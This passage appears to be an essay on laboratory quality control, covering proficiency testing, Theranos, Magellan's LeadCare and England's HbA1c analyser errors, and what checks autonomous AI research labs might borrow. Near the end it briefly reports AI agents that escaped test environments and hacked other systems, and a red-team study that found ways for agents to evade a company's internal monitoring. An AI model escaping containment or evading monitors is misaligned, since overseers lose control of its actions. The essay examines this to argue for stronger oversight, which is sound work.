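Each laboratory must also name a director, who remains responsible for its methods, staff and accuracy even after delegating the work. One person may direct at most five laboratories that run non-waived tests. Since December 2024, directors have had to visit each one in person at least every six months.

Before a laboratory reports patients' results from a new FDA-cleared method, it must confirm on its own premises the accuracy, repeatability and range that the manufacturer states. If the laboratory has altered the method or invented it, it must also determine the smallest amount the test can detect and which substances interfere. The laboratory director must approve autoverification rules, and staff must retest them after a change. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits many laboratories, also expects them to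 have a quick way to switch autoverification off.

Inspectors from the government or an approved accrediting body usually come every two years. They read control records and complaints, and watch people work. A complaint can also prompt an unannounced inspection at other times. CMS can fine a laboratory, suspend its testing or revoke its certificate.

Outside the United States, laboratories usually seek accreditation to ISO 15189, an international standard for medical laboratories that covers the whole testing process. Its 2022 edition puts more weight on patient risk, and laboratories had until the end of 2025 to adopt it. CLIA sets legal minimums, while ISO 15189 often leaves a laboratory to choose its own limits and justify them. This suits laboratories with unusual patients, but it also means two accredited laboratories can hold the same test to different limits.

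### One round of proficiency testing

Of these checks, only proficiency testing compares a laboratory's results with an outside value. A round for one test works as follows.

1. An approved provider posts five samples, three times a year.
2. The laboratory's regular staff run them the way they run patients' samples. They may not compare answers with another laboratory or send the samples elsewhere.
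3. The provider sets a target value for each sample, from a reference method or from the average of the participants' answers, and accepts any answer close enough to it.
4. Four acceptable answers out of five is a pass for most tests. Blood grouping requires all five.
5. A laboratory that fails must find and correct the cause. If it fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, CMS can require training or order it to stop running that test until it has passed two rounds in a row.

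The samples are not fully blind. Staff do not know the values, but they know which tubes are the test.

CMS revised the limits on acceptable error in proficiency testing, which had stood since 1992. According to its *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022), the agency based the new limits on data and clinical relevance, and testing providers tried them out on real results. The providers began applying them on January 1, 2025. ACHC, an accrediting body, counts 29 tests added to the list of required tests and five removed. Most of the revised limits are tighter. The acceptable error for potassium fell from 0.5 to 0.3 mmol/L. For alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that doctors measure in liver and bone disease, it fell from 30% to 20%, according to Westgard QC's *2025 CLIA Acceptance Limits for Proficiency Testing*.

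One of the added tests was HbA1c, the share of a person's haemoglobin that has sugar attached. It reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months, and doctors use it to diagnose diabetes. Genzen writes in CAP Today that CMS first proposed a limit of 10% and settled on 8% after professional bodies objected. Before the change, each provider chose its own limit. According to MLO's *Have you heard about the (other) major regulatory change this year?*, one used 20% and the College of American Pathologists (CAP) used 6%. CAP now grades each laboratory against its own 6% limit and the federal 8% limit.

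The difference matters because diagnosis depends on a cut-off. Suppose an analyser reads 5% too high, with ordinary scatter of 2%. A patient whose true HbA1c is 6.2% would get a result of about 6.5%, the threshold for diabetes.

| How the provider grades the analyser | Chance that it fails a round |
|---|---|
| Against the true value, within 8% | 4% |
| Against the true value, within 6% | 49% |
| Against the average of identical analysers with the same fault, within 6% or 8% | Almost zero |

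Under the federal limit, such an analyser would most likely pass every round for years. The last row describes a weakness that no limit can fix, and a version of it occurred in England in 2024.

### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, claimed to run fast, accurate tests on a drop of blood from a fingertip. Nguyen's appeals court opinion in *USA v. Holmes* (2025), which upheld the fraud convictions of Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, describes how the laboratory ran its tests. The company's own analyser, the Edison, ran only 12 types of test. Theranos ran the rest on other makers' machines, some of which had been modified.

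Theranos's internal checks worked, but management overrode them. Erika Cheung, a laboratory associate, testified that about one control in four failed. *Theranos on the Ropes as Scathing Regulatory Report Is Made Public* (Parloff, 2016) reports the federal inspectors' figure for October 2014 as 29%. A working analyser's control results fall outside 2 SD limits about 5% of the time. Cheung said staff did not test patients on a device that had just failed. But if 29% of checks fail at random, a device has a 92% chance of passing within two tries, so rerunning the control would soon have cleared almost any device.

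Proficiency testing should have exposed the inaccuracy of Theranos's Edison analyzer, but the company ran the proficiency samples on other manufacturers' machines while running patients' samples on the Edison. Mark Pandori, one of its laboratory directors, testified that the Edison and the other machines gave significantly different results on the same tests. Another director, Adam Rosendorff, described management's unwillingness to do proficiency testing properly and pressure to explain away odd results.

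Federal inspectors arrived unannounced at Theranos's laboratory in late 2015. The press had already reported trouble there, and CMS later wrote in a sanctions letter that the visit was partly a response to a complaint. The inspectors concluded that the laboratory put patients in "immediate jeopardy", mainly because of its blood-cell and clotting tests. Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'* reports deficiencies of that type at only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories. In 2016 Theranos voided every result the Edison had produced. KQED's *Theranos Corrects Tens of Thousands of Blood Tests* (2016) puts the total, including results from conventional machines, at tens of thousands over two years. One patient had received a positive HIV result that two later tests contradicted.

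### LeadCare

Magellan Diagnostics makes small devices called LeadCare that measure lead in blood. Its fingerstick tests accounted for more than half of American blood lead tests from 2013 to 2017, according to FDAnews' *Magellan Agrees to Plead Guilty, Pay $42 Million*. The devices could give falsely low results for blood drawn from a vein.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical devicemaker to pay $42M in malfunctions case* reports that Magellan knew of the fault before it released the product in 2013, but told the FDA that it had learned of the problem from customers in late 2014. Customers had complained, but FDA inspectors later found that the company had not passed their complaints on to the agency, Clinical Laboratory News (2017) reports. An FDA official told reporters that the agency noticed the problem only while reviewing Magellan's application for a new LeadCare product in March 2017,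 according to The Legal Examiner, a law-firm site. Two months later, the FDA warned laboratories to stop using the devices on venous blood.

According to *Magellan Diagnostics Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $42 Million*, a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office in Massachusetts, potentially tens of thousands of children and other patients received falsely low results. Three former executives, including the head of quality assurance, also pleaded guilty.

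Few doctors would have questioned a low lead result, because it is reassuring. The laboratories' own checks may not have helped much, since a fault that appears only in blood from a vein might not show up in a prepared control or proficiency sample. CLIA also governs laboratories, but the information was held by a manufacturer, which the FDA regulates separately. The best warning came from complaints, which went to the manufacturer even though it had the most to lose from them.

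### The HbA1c analysers in England

This case involved no fraud, so it is the closest of the three to what an honest research laboratory might face. Some English hospitals measured HbA1c on Trinity Biotech's Premier Hb9210 analyser, which began to give results that were too high. Hospitals and the British equivalents of proficiency testing schemes reported the problem. MHRA's *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™ HbA1c Analyser* (2025), a notice from the British medicines and devices regulator, dates the first report to April 2024.

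Freeman (2026), in *Mass Diabetes Diagnoses in the UK*, describes the three notices from that autumn in which the manufacturer blamed carryover between samples, overdue maintenance and the calibrators, which are samples of known value used to set the analyser's scale. Every batch of calibrator had met Trinity's specification, but earlier batches were near the bottom of the permitted range and recent ones were near the top, so changing batches could make a laboratory's results jump by much of the width of that range. A new calibrator followed in November 2024.

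Laboratory staff and patients' doctors raised the first concerns, according to Westgard QC's *PFLM Response to HbA1c bias review* (2026), a reply by specialists who worked on the case. Luton and Dunstable Hospital invited more than 11,000 people to be retested, and about three quarters came. The first result had been wrong by more than the method's tolerance for 45% of those retested. The diagnosis changed from diabetes to pre-diabetes for 21%, and from pre-diabetes to normal for another 21%.

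The BBC's *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests* reports that at least 55,000 people across England needed new tests. It includes an interview with a woman who had taken the maximum dose of a diabetes drug for months without having diabetes. Freeman describes all 55,000 as misdiagnosed, which is too high. If Luton's 42% held everywhere, about 23,000 people were misdiagnosed, though other hospitals may have used different criteria for recalling patients.

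The specialists criticise some laboratories for judging their analyser against the average of laboratories with the same method, which hides a fault they all share. Very few laboratories tracked the average of their patients' results, which the specialists say would have revealed the bias months earlier. Several of the specialists run proficiency schemes, so they have an interest in better use of them, but the argument about patient averages does not depend on those schemes.

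Freeman's possible causes include a "false sense of security" from ISO 15189 accreditation and the lack of anyone clearly responsible for stopping the test. According to Patient Safety Learning, NHS England would not name all the hospitals, so the Health Service Journal later worked out from their accreditation certificates which ones used the analyser.

Reform has been slow. *Clinical quality in UK laboratory medicine* (Marrington, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) found that hospitals had put little of an earlier national review of diagnostic quality into practice. Britain is now setting up a national committee on diagnostic quality and a team at the regulator to monitor devices after they go on sale. Two British testing schemes have adopted a 5% limit for HbA1c.

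In all three cases, someone noticed the fault long before testing stopped. More sensitive checks would have helped in England, but at Theranos and Magellan the problem was that no one had both the information and the power to stop the machine.

### Did the rules slow automation?

The argument that outside checks slowed automation rests mostly on timing and the burden of compliance. American laboratories were slow to buy automated tracks in the 1990s, just after the CLIA rules took effect in 1992. Laboratories must validate every new method, and those that invent their own tests have more of this work than those that buy them. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have brought in-house tests under its own review. Laboratories fought it as too expensive, and a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025.

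But people who described the stall in American laboratory automation at the time blamed price, low volume and incompatible software. Gruson, Zima and Plebani's 2026 list of obstacles is similar. A conveyor changes how a tube reaches the analyser but not how the sample is measured, so most of the rules barely apply to it.

The evidence that the rules helped people trust automation is better, though indirect. Tests with automatic steps get more favorable complexity scores. The laboratory that Krasowski and colleagues followed raised its automatic release rate to 99.5% while subject to inspection, and a director who has to sign for automatic release rules has a documented way to approve them. Proficiency testing grades the answer regardless of which machine produced it, so a laboratory can replace a technologist with a robot and show that its scores held up. The trust can be misplaced, since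 Theranos held a federal certificate the whole time it was testing patients on the Edison.

Most of the work that accreditation rules require comes from adding new tests, which hospitals do slowly. A research laboratory may change its methods every month, so the same rules would create far more work for it.

### What exists for autonomous research

King wants AI scientists built with rigorous evaluation, complete records of where results came from, and accountability, and warns that they could "automate error". So far, proposals and early arrangements cover only part of this.

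*Safe-SDL* (2026) sets out safety limits for self-driving laboratories, where an agent can write a command that is valid code but physically dangerous. Engineers first define the conditions in which the laboratory may operate, such as maximum temperatures and chemicals that must not be mixed. A controller then adjusts any command that would move the equipment towards a limit too quickly, changing it as little as possible.

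Take a furnace with a limit of 1,000 °C. If T is the current temperature and the controller uses a rate of 0.1 per minute, the rule is

heating rate ≤ 0.1 × (1,000 − T).

At 900 °C the furnace may heat by at most 10 °C a minute, and at 990 °C by at most 1 °C a minute, so it approaches the limit without crossing it. If the agent requests 5 °C a minute at 900 °C, the controller does not change the command. Before any physical step, the system also reserves the equipment, simulates the step and checks the simulation against the limits. Afterwards it confirms what happened.

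The guarantee depends on well-chosen limits and accurate sensors, and it covers harm but not whether the results are correct. A furnace that stays below 1,000 °C can still produce a powder that the software misidentifies.

Erwin Gianchandani of the U.S. National Science Foundation told Scientific American that the agency's team is trying to set standards for a national system of cloud laboratories, covering hardware, software, data collection and sharing, and storage. Such standards would let one laboratory rerun another's protocol, which is necessary for outside checking, but they do not include accuracy requirements for results. The sponsors could add these easily while the network is new.

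The EU AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and it generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes how the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after each disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the testing exemption covers this work. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, however, so much may depend on whether an agent's escape counts as real-world testing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month.

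**Resident evaluators.** The closest equivalent to inspection is an arrangement that Anthropic announced in October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six staff of METR, the nonprofit that estimated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, have access much like an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask them to delay publication.

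Outside researchers with this kind of access have already found faults. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reports that two outside researchers spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models.

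These evaluators may know far more about the company than a CMS inspector learns in a few days. But they cannot order the company to stop anything, and they are there because the company agreed to it, whereas CMS did not need Theranos's permission to enter.

### A research equivalent

A closed-loop laboratory could borrow four practices from hospitals, with changes that the failures suggest.

The first check is blind known samples, which an outside group would prepare and neither the agent nor the staff could identify. In ordinary proficiency testing, the laboratory knows which samples are tests, so Theranos could send them to a better machine. American rules for drug-testing federal employees do require truly blind samples, at about 3% of the total. For a laboratory like the A-Lab, the most useful blind sample would be a mixture of two familiar compounds whose X-ray pattern resembles that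 of a single new one. If one sample in 20 had been blind in the Berkeley glovebox campaign, about 18 of the 352 would have been. Software that misidentified one product in ten would have had an 85% chance of getting at least one of those wrong. Software that erred once in a hundred would have had only a 17% chance, so blind samples mainly catch frequent errors.

Replication elsewhere would catch others, provided the second laboratory does not share the first one's weakness. The English hospitals that compared their results with those from identical analysers learned little. A second laboratory should use a different measurement and, if possible, different analysis software. Replicating a small sample also proves little. If another group remakes ten of 40 announced compounds and all ten are right, as many as nine of the other 30 could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. Remaking all 40 would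 show which of them were right, but even if all were, the laboratory's long-run error rate could still be as high as about 7%.

A named person also has to be responsible and have the authority to stop the machines. Research has a precedent in the FDA's Good Laboratory Practice rules, which followed the discovery of fabricated animal studies in the 1970s. They require each safety study to have a single director and a quality assurance unit that is independent of the study. The independence matters because management at Theranos overruled Rosendorff even though he was the laboratory director. CLIA's cap of five laboratories per director is also worth copying, because agents would make it easy for one scientist to sign off on 50 projects.

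Finally, the laboratory would revalidate after each change of model. Awanui Labs' *HbA1C* shows why a single comparison may not be enough. This New Zealand company switched analysers after comparison studies, but family doctors then noticed unexpectedly high results, which the company corrected in July 2025. A research laboratory can easily run a new model over all its stored raw data and review every conclusion that changes. It should also test each model against a fixed set of known samples, as well as against the previous model. Otherwise small, acceptable changes can add up to a large one, as they could with batches of calibrator.

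### The price, and the objection

The following estimate uses the glovebox laboratory's best rate of 14 samples a day, or about 5,100 a year, and assumes 40 published claims and six model changes a year.

| Check | Samples a year | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Blind samples, one in 20 | 256 | 5.0% |
| Revalidation, 30 known samples per model change | 180 | 3.5% |
| Replication of each claim, at another laboratory | 40 | 0.8% |
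| Total | 476 | 9.3% |

A responsible person who spent one day a week on the job would add 0.2 FTE. This is modest compared with the drug-study laboratories of the 1990s, which ran about one check for every three to six samples. Replication would cost more than running the 40 samples, because the second laboratory also has to set up the procedure. At the earlier figure of $4,000 per protocol, setup would cost $4,000 if all 40 claims shared one procedure and $160,000 if each needed its own. Agents that write protocols should lower the setup cost.

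Researchers can fairly object that such rules would slow exploration. Validating a procedure on 30 samples isn't worthwhile if it will run only 20 times. Most early results in a closed loop are rough guesses that the next round corrects. The aptamer project's second round was very informative, even though most of its apparent successes were false.

CLIA exempts research laboratories that do not report results for the care of individual patients, so its rules apply once someone outside the laboratory will act on the result. A research laboratory could likewise explore freely and apply the full set of checks only to the claims it publishes or sells. If a rival might publish first, the laboratory could release a result immediately, marked as not yet replicated.

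That boundary does not work for physical danger or for agents that can act on other people's computers. A wrong claim does little damage before anyone relies on it, but an overheated reactor or an agent that has left its test environment can do harm immediately. Limits on what the machines may do therefore have to apply from the first experiment, even to work the laboratory never intends to publish.
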